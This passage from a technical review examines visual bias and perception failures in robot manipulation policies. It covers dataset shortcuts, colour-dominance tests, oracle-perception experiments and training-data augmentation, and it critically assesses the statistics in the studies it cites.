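When laboratories pool their data, tasks can become linked to particular visual settings. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection used to train many VLAs, contains over a million recordings from separate projects, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that most contain fewer than ten tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks they counted, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset. Different wordings of the same task may have been counted separately, which would exaggerate the separation. But the images also fall into distinct clusters, so the look of a scene can indicate which project it came from and therefore which tasks are likely.

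Shortcuts can also arise within a single project. In one sub-dataset from Berkeley, people moving around the room changed the background over time. The tasks changed over time too, so some backgrounds became associated with particular tasks. In Language Table, another sub-dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so a policy could not use it to predict what the robot should do.

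Xing and colleagues also tested three policies trained on OXE in a simulator. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon and Coke tasks come from different sub-datasets of OXE. The error looks like the same kind of shortcut, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't identify which cues policies use after training on such a large and varied collection.

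Their mathematical argument separates what matters to the task, *u*, from what doesn't, *v*. In the opening example, *u* is the block's position and *v* is the camera. They assume that *u* and *v* are independent within each sub-dataset. But when the sub-datasets are combined, *v* can indicate which sub-dataset a recording came from, and therefore give information about *u*.

They measure this using mutual information, *I*(*u*, *v*), the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. They divide it by the average entropy of the two variables, where entropy, *H*, is the number of bits needed on average to specify a value:

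normalised mutual information = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / [*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)]

For two equally weighted sub-datasets with no positions or cameras in common, this becomes

4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v* within each sub-dataset. In the opening example, each day has one position and one camera, so *C* is zero and the score is 100%. If each day had four equally common positions and four equally common cameras, each of the four entropies would be 2 bits. *C* would be 8, and the score would fall to 33%.

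Although the score is lower, the camera still reveals with certainty whether the block is on the left or the right. Xing and colleagues prove that the mutual information is exactly 1 bit however diverse the two sets are. But there are now four possible positions on each side, so a policy that used only the camera would reach towards the correct side and usually miss. Training may therefore favour policies that locate the block. This plausibly explains the experiments, though the formula doesn't prove that a policy will learn this way.

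**Overlap between the sets.** A second formula gives an upper limit on the score when the sub-datasets share some positions or cameras:

1 − *C* / (*C* + 4 − *O*)

*O* measures the overlap and ranges from 0 to 4. When every position and camera appears in both sets, *O* is 4 and the limit is zero, which would mean no shortcut is available.

This limit is wrong in general because it ignores how often each shared value appears in each set. Suppose the block is on the left in 90% of Monday's recordings and camera A films 90% of them, independently of the block's position. On Tuesday, both figures are 10%. Every position and camera appears on both days, so the formula gives a limit of zero. But across both days, the block is on the left in 82% of camera A's recordings, so the camera is still a useful shortcut. The proof works if the shared values are equally common in both sets. Adding a few recordings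 that mix the pairings may therefore leave much of the shortcut in place.

The third part of the argument concerns how different the cues look between the sets. Xing and colleagues analyse a simple linear model, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. At the start of training, each weight changes in proportion to its cue's covariance with the right answer, so cues with more widely separated values get larger weights.

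For example, suppose the correct output is −1 for left and +1 for right. The instruction is also −1 or +1, but the view is −10 or +10. If both weights start at zero, the view's weight grows ten times as fast. The view's values are also ten times as large, so the view contributes 100 times as much to the output as the instruction does. Once the model fits the data, about 99% of its output comes from the view, so it follows the view when the view and the instruction disagree.

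In OXE, instructions differ less between sub-datasets than images do, which might explain why policies follow the scene instead of the words. A VLA is much more complicated than this linear model and can rescale its inputs, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It fits the finding that moving the two ranges of viewpoints closer together weakened the shortcut.

### Which cue wins when two conflict?

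Qi and colleagues ran ten conflict tests, including the one between colour and shape described earlier. The tests covered every pair of five factors: the verb and the object's colour, type, size and place on the table. Their score, the Factor Dominance Rate (FDR), is the number of times the policy followed the first factor minus the number of times it followed the second, divided by the sum of the two counts. It runs from 100% for a policy that always follows the first factor to −100% for one that always follows the second.

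The blue star and red cup mentioned earlier are the paper's illustration. In the experiment, each policy trained on 300 demonstrations using six pairs of colour and object type, including red cubes and yellow spheres. In a test, a policy might get a request for the red sphere when the table held only a red cube and a yellow sphere. Moving toward the cube showed that it had followed colour, while moving toward the sphere showed that it had followed object type. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify videos of 400 attempts per policy and left out those in which the arm moved toward neither object.

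The table shows, in percentages, how strongly colour dominated each of the other factors. Genie-Envisioner is a video-prediction model, and the other five are VLAs.

| Policy | Colour over object type | Colour over size | Colour over place | Colour over verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 38.6 | 4.0 |
| π0 | 42.1 | 52.4 | 32.6 | 6.0 |
| X-VLA | 31.0 | 56.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 22.8 | 52.4 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
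| Genie-Envisioner | 22.2 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5 | 33.6 | 39.5 | 6.2 |

Colour took priority over object type, size and place in all six policies, but its lead over the verb was small in five of them. From all ten tests, Qi and colleagues derive a general ranking with colour first, then object type, place, verb and size, although OpenVLA-OFT doesn't follow it closely.

If all 400 attempts counted, a score near zero would have a margin of error of about ten points. Colour's lead over object type is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even for OpenVLA-OFT, unless the researchers excluded more than two-thirds of its attempts. But the scores of OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T-N1.7 and Genie-Envisioner in that column are too close to rank them. The judge also makes mistakes, and agreed with people on 88.7% of labels in a sample of 80 attempts by π0.5.

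The demonstrations gave colour no advantage over object type, so the policies' greater reliance on colour must have another cause. Qi and colleagues suggest that vision components pick up colour reliably and that colour is especially likely to create shortcuts in large training sets. Image resolution could also contribute, since a patch of red may be easier to recognise in an image only 256 pixels square than the difference between a star and a pyramid. The experiment can't separate these influences.

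Qi and colleagues also use the order to decide which demonstrations to record. Their five factors make 6,480 possible instructions, too many to demonstrate individually, so they propose concentrating on the factors that policies neglect, such as size and verb. With this strategy, GR00T-N1.7 on a real arm succeeded in 119 of 192 attempts across three kitchen tasks, compared with 88 for random sampling with the same number of demonstrations. The strategy also did better in most simulated tests, but when verb and size varied together, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of attempts with it and 68% with random sampling.

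The paper's text describes extra coverage for neglected factors, but its pseudocode treats every factor the same way and never uses the dominance scores. Some or all of the improvement could come from covering the combinations systematically, so the gains don't establish that the scores identified the right problem.

### Does a policy that picks red prefer red?

The requested object was missing in the colour-against-shape test, but Li and colleagues tested two policies, π0.5 and Motus, in scenes where the requested block was always present. Motus predicts a short video of what will happen along with its actions.

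Each scene held a red, a blue and a green block. The researchers asked for the red block in one trial and the blue block in another, then swapped the positions of those two blocks and repeated both trials. With 20 starting arrangements, this gave 80 trials per policy, or 40 pairs in which only the instruction changed.

Motus touched red first in 48 of its 80 trials, green in 19 and blue in 13. In 38 of the 40 pairs of trials, it touched the same colour whichever block the researchers asked for, and it followed both instructions in one pair. π0.5 touched the same colour in nine pairs and followed both instructions in 29.

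Motus still succeeded in 40% of trials, mostly because the block it tended to choose was sometimes the one requested. It touched the correct block first in 25 of 40 trials when asked for red, but in only 7 of 40 when asked for blue.

Both colour and position appear to have influenced which object Motus touched first. In the original layout, it touched red first in 26 of 40 trials and blue first in two. After the colours swapped positions, it touched red first in 22 trials and blue first in 11. If Motus had chosen by position alone, blue would have taken over red's original lead. Li and colleagues warn that these results don't establish a universal colour preference, or that position causes the choice.

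Li and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the order of actions in the training data. The policies trained on demonstrations from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated collection of tasks for two-armed robots. Each of the relevant block tasks has one fixed goal, so the robot never needs the instruction to determine which block to move. If the demonstrations always start with the same block, a policy can learn to start with that block regardless of the instruction.

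To test this, the researchers changed the instructions in unmodified training tasks. When asked to pick up the blue block, five of six policies never moved it first in 100 attempts. The sixth, π0.5, moved it first in 15 of 20. When asked for the largest block in a third task, eight policies moved it first in one of 160 attempts. In all three tasks, policies tended to start with the block that the demonstrations handled first. The researchers had predicted this for the size task before they collected the data. They didn't run the direct test, which would be to retrain policies on demonstrations that handle the blocks in a different order.

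Motus's predicted videos suggest that its errors came from choosing the wrong block rather than from clumsy movement. A block could be identified as the target in 77 of the 80 videos, and the arm later touched that block every time. In 46 cases, it was the wrong block. The instruction also had little influence on how Motus began to move. Changing the requested colour altered its first joint commands by an average of 0.096 radians, compared with 0.220 radians when only the random starting noise changed. For π0.5, changing the colour had the larger effect, at 0.191 radians compared with 0.028 for the noise.

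The training demonstrations can't be the whole explanation. Nine of the twelve policies in the study reportedly learned from the same RoboTwin demonstrations, yet two of them, π0.5 and LingBot-VA, followed colour instructions much better than most of the others. In a related test with three coloured blocks, LingBot-VA moved the requested block first under every instruction in all ten starting arrangements, and π0.5 did so in six. Their network designs or earlier training must have made some difference, though the study doesn't establish which.

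### Where does MOKA's colour bias come from?

A modular agent can develop a colour bias without training on demonstrations of the task. Liu and colleagues looked for the source of MOKA's bias in two of its steps, the VLM's description of the block and the detector's search for it.

The VLM, Qwen-VL-Max, described the same block inconsistently, calling it a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block". Adding, omitting or changing a colour word can affect what the detector finds.

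The VLM's most frequent colour words were grey, red, blue and green. Liu and colleagues think it may have called some blocks grey because of shadows, and used the other three words often because they are common colours. But frequency alone doesn't establish a preference, because the 141 test colours include many shades that a person would also call blue or green. Testing for a preference requires comparing the VLM's words with human names for the same blocks.

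The same problem affects the paper's analysis of shape words. "Cube", "cylinder" and "object" made up 76% of the total, which the paper attributes to a bias that the VLM probably learned in training. But six of the benchmark's nine contexts use the same baseline shape, so even accurate descriptions would use some shape words more often than others.

To examine the second step, the researchers replaced the VLM's colour word with a similar colour and gave the new phrase to the detector, Grounding DINO. The detector's confidence rose by more than 0.03 in 17.78% of cases. For example, the VLM might label a block blue when the phrase "purple block" produces higher confidence in the detector.

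This figure shows a mismatch between the two components, but it isn't a failure rate. The detector could find the same block with either phrase, especially in a scene with only one block, and the test doesn't show which colour word was more accurate. Liu and colleagues conclude that errors in the two steps compound. They don't report whether MOKA failed more often when the VLM and the detector disagreed, which would be the most useful evidence for that claim.

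SimpleAgent, which uses the same VLM as MOKA but has no detector, succeeded in 48% of attempts in the colour test, compared with only 23% for MOKA. Yet MOKA did far better than SimpleAgent under small camera rotations and changes in camera distance, where the block was always red. MOKA therefore seems to have a particular problem with colour, and the hand-over from VLM to detector is a likely cause. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the agents also control the arm differently.

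### Do robots inherit colour bias from VLMs?

The agents may have inherited their preference for strong colours from VLMs, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. They present it as a finding in their abstract but only as likely in their results section.

In their own data, replacing Qwen-VL-Max with GPT-4o barely changed MOKA's colour bias, from 139% to 135%, which complicates the idea. The two VLMs may share the same preference, but we would also expect little change if the bias came from something outside the VLM, such as the detector or the low contrast between pale blocks and the table.

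A preference for strong colours is even harder to trace in π0, because it could have come from the VLM's original training, the robot recordings or the final simulated demonstrations.

A fairly easy first test would be to prompt each VLM to locate the block in the benchmark's images, one colour at a time, and check whether it makes more errors on the colours with which the robot fails. A match would support the idea that policies inherit the weakness from their VLMs, although low contrast could make the same colours difficult for both. A stronger test would train several copies of a VLM on images with different colour distributions, then build an otherwise identical policy from each, using the same demonstrations. If the policies then failed on different colours, the difference would have to come from the VLM's training.

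## Do perception errors cause most manipulation failures?

The shortcuts and colour mismatches described so far affect how a robot interprets its images, but a robot can also fail because it plans badly or drops an object. In the studies that separate these causes, perception errors account for between 4% and about a third of failures, so they are a common cause but not usually the main one. When a policy faces an unfamiliar camera view, however, most of its failures can come from how it handles the images.

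All these figures depend on how researchers decide where a failure began, because a misjudged position and a clumsy movement can look identical on video.

### Why early errors can dominate

Suppose a robot has to complete four stages to put a block in a box. It finds the block and the box 80% of the time, makes a workable plan 95% of the time, grasps the block 90% of the time and places it correctly 95% of the time. If the stages are independent, its total success rate is

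0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 65%

The table shows where the other 35% of attempts go wrong, and what would happen if one stage never failed. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | Success at this stage | Share of failures that begin here | Total success if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 80 | 57 | 81 |
| Planning | 95 | 11 | 68 |
| Grasp | 90 | 22 | 72 |
| Placement | 95 | 10 | 68 |

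Perception goes wrong in 20 of every 100 attempts, which accounts for 57% of the 35 failures. Its share is this large partly because perception is the least reliable stage and partly because it comes first. Perception or planning has already ruined 24 attempts by the time the robot tries to grasp the block, so a bad grasp can spoil only the remaining 76. If all four stages were 90% reliable, 29% of failures would still begin in perception and only 21% in placement.

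Although 57% of failures begin in perception, perfect perception would prevent only about 46% of all failures. It would raise total success from 65% to 81%, removing about 16 of the 35 failures in every 100 attempts. In the other four attempts that fail at perception, the robot would find the block and then make a different mistake. Counting a failure against perception only when every other stage would have succeeded also gives 46%.

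Perception's share of failures can fall much further if observers record only the mistake they can see. Suppose half of the perception errors are small position errors, which look like missed grasps on video. Perception's share would drop to 29% and the share attributed to grasping would rise to 50%, although the robot's behaviour hadn't changed.

This arithmetic assumes that the robot looks once and then acts. Many policies take new images as the robot moves and can sometimes correct an early mistake. If the robot had a second, independent chance to find the block, its perception would succeed 96% of the time, and only 18% of failures would begin with a perception error. But if it made the same mistake both times, the second look wouldn't help, and the share would stay at 57%. Two systems with the same error rate on the first look can therefore have very different failure rates.

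### How researchers trace a failure to its source

One way to identify the cause of a failure is to label the earliest causal error. A reviewer goes through the video and the system's records from the start of the attempt and marks the first error without which the robot would probably have succeeded. If the robot misnames a block but later corrects itself, that error doesn't count. Reviewers have to judge what would have happened without the error, so two of them may label the same attempt differently.

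Labelling failures works best for modular agents, because with a VLA an observer usually has to infer what went wrong from the robot's movement. The categories also need clear boundaries, which the broad category of execution failures in the MOKA trials lacked.

The other method is to replace the system's own perception with the true state of the scene from the simulator, called oracle perception, and measure how much success improves when everything else stays the same. Researchers don't have to interpret individual failures, but the system needs a separate perception step to replace. The result also depends on what the oracle supplies, because a list of visible objects helps much less than their exact positions and shapes.

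Tests with oracle perception measure how many failures better perception could prevent, so they would give 46% rather than 57% in the example above. Researchers can also make perception worse, for instance by hiding some objects, but this doesn't show why a robot fails under normal conditions, because even a robot with perfect perception will fail if someone covers its cameras.

### What perfect perception leaves unsolved

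In *RoboScript*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with a modular agent in simulation. A language model writes a short program that calls perception and motion-planning tools. The perception tools detect objects in images from several depth cameras, match the detections across views and build a 3D model of the scene. Another network proposes a grip for the object, and a motion planner looks for a path that avoids obstacles.

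To measure how much imperfect perception lowers success, Chen and colleagues chose the ten objects with the highest grasp success and made ten attempts with each. When the agent used its own detections instead of the simulator's true object positions, success fell by 10.1% on a pick-and-place task and by 6.0% on a task that required opening a drawer and putting an object inside. Replacing the true shapes in the motion planner with shapes reconstructed from the cameras lowered success by 14.0% and 15.0%, respectively. They don't say whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the earlier success rate.

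Perception errors caused more problems by distorting the motion planner's map of the scene than by disrupting detection of the target. In one case, the agent drew a box around the target that was so large it also enclosed the robot. The motion planner then treated the arm as colliding with itself and rejected every movement. The earliest error was in perception, although the planner's error message alone would suggest a planning failure.

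The same agent often failed even when the simulator supplied the true positions of all objects. In a separate test of eight tasks under this condition, GPT-4 wrote a correct program for every task, but the agent completed only 28 of 80 attempts (35%). It put a brown cup on a plate in nine of ten attempts but never swapped an apple with a banana or cleared the table. The 52 failures must have begun in grasping or motion, because the object positions and programs were correct. However, a network still estimated where to grip each object, and some researchers would count that as perception.

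An object's shape can make it hard to carry, even when the robot sees it well. In ten drawer trials with an orange, the arm opened the drawer every time but never got the orange inside. Chen and colleagues found that a thin two-fingered gripper holds round objects unstably, so a sudden turn or acceleration can dislodge them.

Combining these results into a single share of failures caused by perception would be wrong. The test of imperfect perception used the objects that were easiest to grasp, which minimized physical failures, while the eight-task test included long and difficult tasks.

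Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, made a similar comparison for household planning. Their agent uses GPT-5.2 to choose actions such as picking up a bottle or opening a door in a simulated apartment. The simulator carries out the action if the object is within reach and in a suitable state, so the agent can't fumble a grasp. At each step, the agent receives a list of the objects in view. The table shows the results for different sources of that list.

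| Source of the object list | Success (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator (oracle perception) | 74 | 26.6 |
| Simulator, with 20% of objects removed at random | 72 | 26.6 |
| Simulator, with 40% of objects removed at random | 64 | 31.0 |
| VLM looking at the image | 62 | 34.0 |

The agent failed in 38% of tasks with a VLM and 26% with oracle perception, so perfect perception removed about a third of the failures. The remaining failures happened even though the agent had a correct list of the objects in front of it.

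The sample is small. Lim and colleagues say they used 45 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 45 gives 74%. All the success rates fit 50 tasks. If there were 50, the VLM succeeded on six fewer tasks than the oracle and one fewer than the condition in which 40% of objects were removed at random.

Lim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the VLM's errors do more harm than random ones because they are systematic. For example, the VLM might overlook a refrigerator in a task that requires one. This is plausible, because if the simulator removes a new random 40% of objects at each step, the refrigerator has only about a 6% chance of being removed three times in a row, whereas a VLM that doesn't recognise it may miss it every time. But a difference of one task isn't evidence that systematic errors do more harm. The agent also used almost twice as many tokens (the units of text that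 a language model processes) with the VLM as with the oracle. Lim and colleagues attribute this to longer and less productive reasoning, but some of the increase could be the VLM's own tokens, if they included those in the total.

The experiment may also underestimate how often poor perception causes failures. Even in the VLM condition, the agent had a correct inventory of every room, and the software matched each type of object that the VLM named to the right objects in the simulator. An agent without this help would probably have failed more often.

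Memory affected success more than perception did in this system. When Lim and colleagues removed the agent's running summary of what it had already done, its success rate dropped from 74% to 38%, even with oracle perception. Without the summary, the agent kept returning to things it had already finished.

They also claim, as a main result, that locating named objects is not the dominant source of failure, because seven language models each succeeded in more than 66% of the basic tasks. They qualify this claim with the words "under oracle perception", which means the models never had to recognise anything in an image. These results therefore can't show how often the models would have failed to do so.

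### What inspections of failures have found

In *EMBODIEDBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled 110 failed attempts by GPT-4o at simulated tasks, ten from each of six groups of household tasks and five groups of manipulation tasks. In the household tasks, GPT-4o chose from ready-made actions such as "find an apple". In the manipulation tasks, it controlled an arm by specifying the gripper's position and angle.

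Before acting, GPT-4o describes the image, reflects on its progress, reasons about what to do next and writes a plan. Yang and colleagues classified each error by the step in which it occurred. Mistakes in the description are perception errors, those in the reflection or reasoning are reasoning errors, and those in the plan are planning errors. In the percentages below, the 23% for reasoning errors in manipulation is 100% minus the other two shares.

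| Tasks | Perception | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 4 | 41 | 55 |
| Manipulation | 33 | 23 | 44 |

The difference between 4% and 33% is unlikely to be due to chance, even in samples this small. Both figures come from the same model and labelling scheme. When GPT-4o chooses "find an apple", the simulator locates the apple, which leaves little for GPT-4o to perceive. Without images, its household success rate rose from 56.3% to 58.0% in one environment and fell from 59.0% to 56.0% in another, while its manipulation success rate fell from 28.9% to 16.2%.

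Yang and colleagues counted more planning errors than perception errors in manipulation, but the difference could be due to chance. With about 50 failures, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 24 points. The total used to calculate the percentages is also unclear, because 33% of 50 would be 16.5 failures. The published percentages would fit a total of 45 or 54, so they may have left out some attempts or recorded more than one error in others.

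The unclear line between planning and perception errors is an even bigger problem. Yang and colleagues attribute the planning errors in manipulation to inaccurate gripper poses. To choose a pose, GPT-4o has to work out where the object is and which way it is facing, so another team might reasonably label some of these mistakes as perception errors. Relabeling a quarter of the planning errors this way would swap the two shares, to 44% for perception and 33% for planning.

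GPT-4o also had a lot of help with perception. Software drew a numbered box around each object and listed the object's 3D coordinates, so GPT-4o mainly had to match a phrase such as "the star" to the right number. Removing the boxes reduced its success rate on the basic manipulation tasks from 39.6% to 27.1%. If it had also had to estimate the coordinates, perception errors would presumably have caused a larger share of its failures.

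Even with this help, GPT-4o often misidentified objects, and these mistakes made up 22% of its manipulation errors. One group of tasks describes the target by its appearance, as in "the green object with five evenly spaced points". GPT-4o succeeded in 19.4% of these tasks both with and without images. Without images, it could still guess a numbered object from the text, but images apparently gave it no overall benefit, even though these tasks should have needed them most.

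It also had few chances to detect a mistake. In manipulation, it averaged 2.6 plans and 12.9 movements per attempt, so it usually moved about five times before it processed a new image.

#### Near misses on a real robot

In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) studied failures on a physical two-armed robot. They ran four policies on tasks such as wiping a dish, unzipping a bag and putting a sponge into a pot, with 50 attempts for each combination of policy, task and test condition.

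When they moved the objects to new positions, OpenVLA-OFT put the sponge in the pot in 11% of attempts, and RDT-1B, another VLA, did so in 12%. Yet they report that these two policies brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time. In the sponge task, the gripper then often missed by less than a centimetre. If the 80% applies to all attempts at this task, more than three-quarters of the failures happened after the gripper had come close to the sponge.

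These policies therefore usually went to the right object and the right side of the table. They could still have had a perception problem, because misjudging the sponge's position by 8 millimetres causes the same miss as moving 8 millimetres too far.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the missed grasps mainly to errors in locating the object in the image and to noise in the depth measurements. They didn't run an experiment to separate these causes from inaccurate movement, and they don't report how many failures fell into each category. They acknowledge that several symptoms can occur together, which makes it hard to identify a cause.

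In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0 succeeded in 80% of attempts at the sponge task when the objects had moved. The other two VLAs used the same arms and cameras, so sensor noise and mechanical inaccuracy can't be the main reason they failed so often. The difference probably comes from what the policies had learned. The team trained π0 further on each task separately but trained the other two on all the tasks together, so the comparison doesn't show that π0's design is better.

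They also describe a failure that had little to do with locating objects. When asked to put the sponge in the pot, the robot began to clean the dish. The policy may have perceived the pot correctly and still started a familiar routine with the sponge.

### What happens when the movements get coarser?

Researchers can also test how much movement precision matters by making a policy's movements less precise while leaving its perception alone. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *PaceVLA* while trying to make robots work faster. They merged each pair of consecutive movement commands from GR00T N1.5, a VLA, into one, so that the arm followed its planned path in half as many steps. They merged the commands only when the robot ran, without changing what the network had learned.

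They also built PaceVLA, an extended version of the policy that switches between fine and coarse movements. It tends to use coarse movements when reaching for or carrying an object, and fine ones around grasping and placing. The table gives percentage success rates on real robots. The scores for stacking, sweeping and scrubbing include partial credit.

| Task | Normal movements | All movements coarse | PaceVLA |
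|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 81.3 | 62.5 | 84.4 |
| Load an air fryer | 81.3 | 53.1 | 81.3 |
| Stack cups | 84.4 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| Sweep a table | 62.5 | 48.4 | 59.4 |
| Dispense soap and scrub | 64.1 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Handle packages on a conveyor | 86.0 | 72.0 | 94.0 |

Coarse movements reduced success in all six tasks, by an average of about 20 points. Most tasks had 32 attempts per condition, so some of the individual drops could be due to chance, but probably not all six. The same network interpreted the images in the first two columns, so the loss must have started with the movements. Perception may have become less accurate afterwards, since a faster arm can end up in positions that were rare in the policy's training data.

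PaceVLA's results suggest that precision matters most around contact with an object, although its extra training may also have helped. This fits the misses of less than a centimetre that Zhang and colleagues saw. But making movements coarser, like randomly removing objects in PRISM, tests how sensitive a system is to damage at one stage. It doesn't show how many of GR00T N1.5's ordinary failures, which occur in about one in five pick-and-place attempts, began with an imprecise movement.

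### Does better visual information always help?

Oracle experiments depend on a system being able to use better information, and several results from EmbodiedBench show that it can't always do so. Adding either a wrist-camera view or images from the previous two steps made GPT-4o worse at manipulation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models they tested had trouble combining several images and sometimes got the current state of the scene wrong. Manipulation results were also better with images 500 pixels square than with images 700 pixels square.

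Numbered boxes around objects improved manipulation but made navigation worse, possibly because the boxes covered parts of the scene that the agent needed to find its way.

In PRISM, Lim and colleagues gave the agent a floor plan of the apartment as well as its written list of rooms and objects. Success fell from 74% to 72%. They think the map sometimes led the agent to the nearest room when the written list pointed to a more suitable one. The drop is probably only one task, which is too small a difference to show that the map did harm, but the map clearly didn't help much.

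If an agent does no better, or even does worse, with oracle perception, that doesn't show that its own perception was accurate. The planner may handle the format of the true state badly, or the state may be so detailed that the planner fails to pick out the relevant parts. Supplying the same information in more than one format can help test this. If success varies heavily with the format, the results depend on how well the planner reads its input as well as on how many errors the perception step makes.

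### Which systems fail because of perception?

For agents that plan household tasks with ready-made actions, the evidence points mostly to planning, reasoning and memory as the causes of failure. Perception errors made up 4% of GPT-4o's failures in EmbodiedBench's household tasks, and removing the PRISM agent's memory summary hurt its performance three times as much as replacing the oracle with a VLM. The ready-made actions handle much of the perception, so these results don't apply to a robot that has to find and grasp a real object.

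When a VLM controls an arm more directly, perception matters much more. Perception errors made up a third of the labelled failures in EmbodiedBench's manipulation tasks, even with the numbered boxes and coordinates. The share could be higher if some of the bad gripper poses resulted from misjudged positions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer VLM may make fewer recognition errors. That would reduce the share of failures that begin in perception, unless its planning improved just as much.

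In modular agents with conventional motion planners, grasping and motion can cause many failures by themselves. Even when given perfect object positions and correct programs, RoboScript's agent failed in 65% of attempts. A better detector couldn't have prevented any of those failures, but a better way of choosing grasps might have prevented some.

We don't have a reliable estimate of the share of failures in vision-language-action models (VLAs) that perception errors cause. The most common failure that Zhang and colleagues describe is a near miss, which an error in either perception or movement could cause. VLAs also have no separate perception step, so we can't measure the share by replacing that step with an oracle.

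However, a VLA's failures are much easier to trace when researchers change only what it sees. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, camera changes cut the success rate of π0.5 without a wrist view from 91.1% to 16.8%, while the objects, the arm and the required movements stayed the same. If the policy would otherwise have kept failing in about 9% of attempts, the new views caused about 89% of its failures. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because LIBERO-Plus leaves out many of the variants that most models could solve. Still, the same policy could fail mainly for physical reasons in a familiar scene and mainly for visual reasons after the camera moves.

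### Why a perception error is not the same as a visual bias

A perception error is a mistake about the scene in a single attempt, whereas visual bias is a pattern across many attempts. A robot can have either without the other.

The four-stage robot, whose perception succeeds 80% of the time, illustrates this. Suppose one such robot finds 80% of both red and grey blocks, while another finds 95% of red blocks and 65% of grey ones. The later stages are the same for both. The table shows their success rates in per cent.

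| Robot | Red block | Grey block | Average | Share of failures that begin in perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal perception | 65 | 65 | 65 | 57 |
| Unequal perception | 77 | 53 | 65 | 57 |

The two robots have the same average success rate, and perception causes the same share of their failures, but only the second has a colour bias. We therefore can't tell whether a robot is biased from the fact that 57% of failures begin in perception. Researchers would have to report the failures separately for each colour.

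Visual bias can also occur without a perception error. When Xing and colleagues swapped the cameras in their experiment with two bags, π0 may have located both bags correctly and still reached for the wrong one, because the view had become a cue for which bag to pick up. Better object detection wouldn't correct this mistake.

Researchers could find out whether a modular agent's bias comes from perception by combining the two kinds of test. They would run the agent with red and grey blocks, first with its own perception and then with oracle perception. In the example, the 24-point gap between red and grey would disappear with oracle perception, and the robot would succeed with 81% of blocks of either colour. If a gap remained, it would have to arise after perception, perhaps in a planner that responds differently to the word "grey". MOKA would be a good candidate because its colour errors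 may arise when the VLM passes a description to the detector.

The same test is harder to run on a VLA such as π0, which has no input for the block's true position. Researchers could train a version that receives coordinates instead of images, but that would be a different policy and might not behave the same way. They would have to examine or alter π0's internal activations to learn whether it gets the grey block's position wrong, or locates the block correctly and then acts differently.

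## Which changes reduce visual bias?

Researchers have tried to reduce visual bias by rewriting the robot's instructions, training it on more varied images, and correcting for changes in the camera's position. Several of these changes greatly raise success with unfamiliar colours or views. But reducing bias requires making success more even across colours and views, and fewer of the changes have clearly done that.

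A new training method can lower RoboView-Bias's bias coefficient without narrowing the gap in success rates between colours, because the coefficient divides by the mean success rate. Suppose a robot picks up 40% of red blocks and 20% of grey ones, and the new method raises these rates to 80% and 60%. The coefficient would drop from 33% to 14%, but the gap would still be 20 points. A change meant to reduce bias might also work only for the colours or views that appeared in training, or make the robot ignore something that another task needs, such as colour.

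### Rewriting the instruction

Liu and colleagues propose a semantic grounding layer, which makes a vague instruction more specific before the agent acts on it. A VLM first lists each object's category, colour, size and position, and whether it is solid or hollow. Hand-written rules then check whether several objects share a category. If they do, the layer adds to the instruction the attribute that best distinguishes them, giving priority to colour. For example, "stack the cube" might become "put the small red cube on the larger cube".

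In a test that varied both the block's colour and the wording of the instruction, the layer reduced MOKA's bias by 54.5%. SimpleAgent and π0 improved less.

MOKA may have gained more from the layer than SimpleAgent and π0 because its VLM described the same block inconsistently to the detector, and a more specific instruction probably makes those descriptions more consistent. SimpleAgent has no detector, and π0 processes words and images together, so neither depends on such descriptions. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gains to the simplicity of the scenes, where a fuller description adds little. That may be part of the reason, but MOKA worked in the same scenes, so it doesn't explain why MOKA gained more.

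The layer makes an agent rely more on colour, and the colour word still comes from a VLM. A wrong colour word could therefore send the arm to the wrong block, even if the user never mentioned colour.

It is also unclear how much of the 54.5% is a reduction in visual bias. Some of it could come from lower sensitivity to wording or from a higher success rate. Liu and colleagues report the bias coefficients for this test but not the success rates. If the layer raised MOKA's success rate from 23%, as in the main colour test, to 50%, the spread expected from chance with five attempts per instance would fall from about 82% to 45%, even if the real bias stayed the same.

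### Adding variety to the training data

Fei and colleagues replayed the recorded movements from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered versions of the simulated scenes. They changed the camera, lighting, textures, image noise or instruction, or added objects, and kept only the replays that still completed the task. This gave them more than 20,000 demonstrations, which they used to train OpenVLA-OFT further.

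On LIBERO-Plus, success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and success with noisy images rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. But when the arm started in a different position, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

This contrast arises because the replays vary the camera position but always show the same reach. An arm that starts with different joint angles needs a movement that the replays don't contain. The contrast also suggests that the camera gain came from the new views and not just from 100,000 more training steps, which would presumably have helped with arm positions too.

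Fei and colleagues separated the training and test views by only 5 degrees on a sphere around the scene. Their result therefore shows that a policy can handle small gaps between familiar views, but it provides little evidence about views well outside the training range. New views also have to vary independently of the task, or they can create the kind of shortcut that Xing and colleagues found.

The training probably made success more even across camera views, because a high average leaves less room for variation. For an average success rate *p*, the largest possible ratio of standard deviation to mean is

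√[(1 − *p*) / *p*]

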